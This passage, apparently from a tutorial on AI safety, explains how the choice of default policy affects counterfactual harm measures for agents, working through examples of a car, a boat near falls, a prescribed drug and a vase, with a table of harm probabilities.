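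### When the default is harmful

A bad default makes harmful actions look harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car does no damage compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The table shows the same effect for the boat, assuming the pilot moors on reaching the slow bank.

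| Action | Probability of harm | Counterfactual harm if a boat left alone stays at the pier | Counterfactual harm if a boat left alone drifts into the fast channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Push off hard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (B) Set the autopilot | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| (C) Drift into the fast channel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (D) Drift along the slow bank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the check gives the same result for a pilot who moors safely and one who goes over the falls. Following the road would be a better default for the car than doing nothing, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task.

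Even a sensible default can hide harm, because the default action counts as harmless by definition. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the counterfactual harm is 0, although the drug clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default should depend on the question. They would compare the drug with no treatment to find out whether it did harm, and with standard care to find out whether the doctor was negligent. This is reasonable for a human inquiry, but for an automatic check, somebody has to choose the question in advance.

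"Doing nothing" may not be well defined, since it could mean that the agent stands still, that somebody switches it off, or that nobody ever switched it on. Chance also complicates the comparison. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't stop the person when they would knock it over, or break the vase when they wouldn't, so its action has to be compared with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with the average. A simulator can replay the same random events, but according to the paper it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

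A default policy can serve two purposes, which is part of the difficulty. In the 2020 paper, it represents what would happen without the agent's intervention, whether or not that is safe. In *Do No Harm*, it is a fallback the agent could use to avoid harm, and a better fallback makes the test stricter. For instance, the truck's default only brakes, so if swerving would have prevented a collision but braking would not, the truck can crash without causing harm by this measure.

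The strictest default is the safest policy available. Subtracting the two averages then gives expected future harm minus the least future harm, which is the harm that better choices could have avoided. This removes the problem of the harmful default, but we then have to work out the safest policy, and a hand-designed default was meant to avoid that work.
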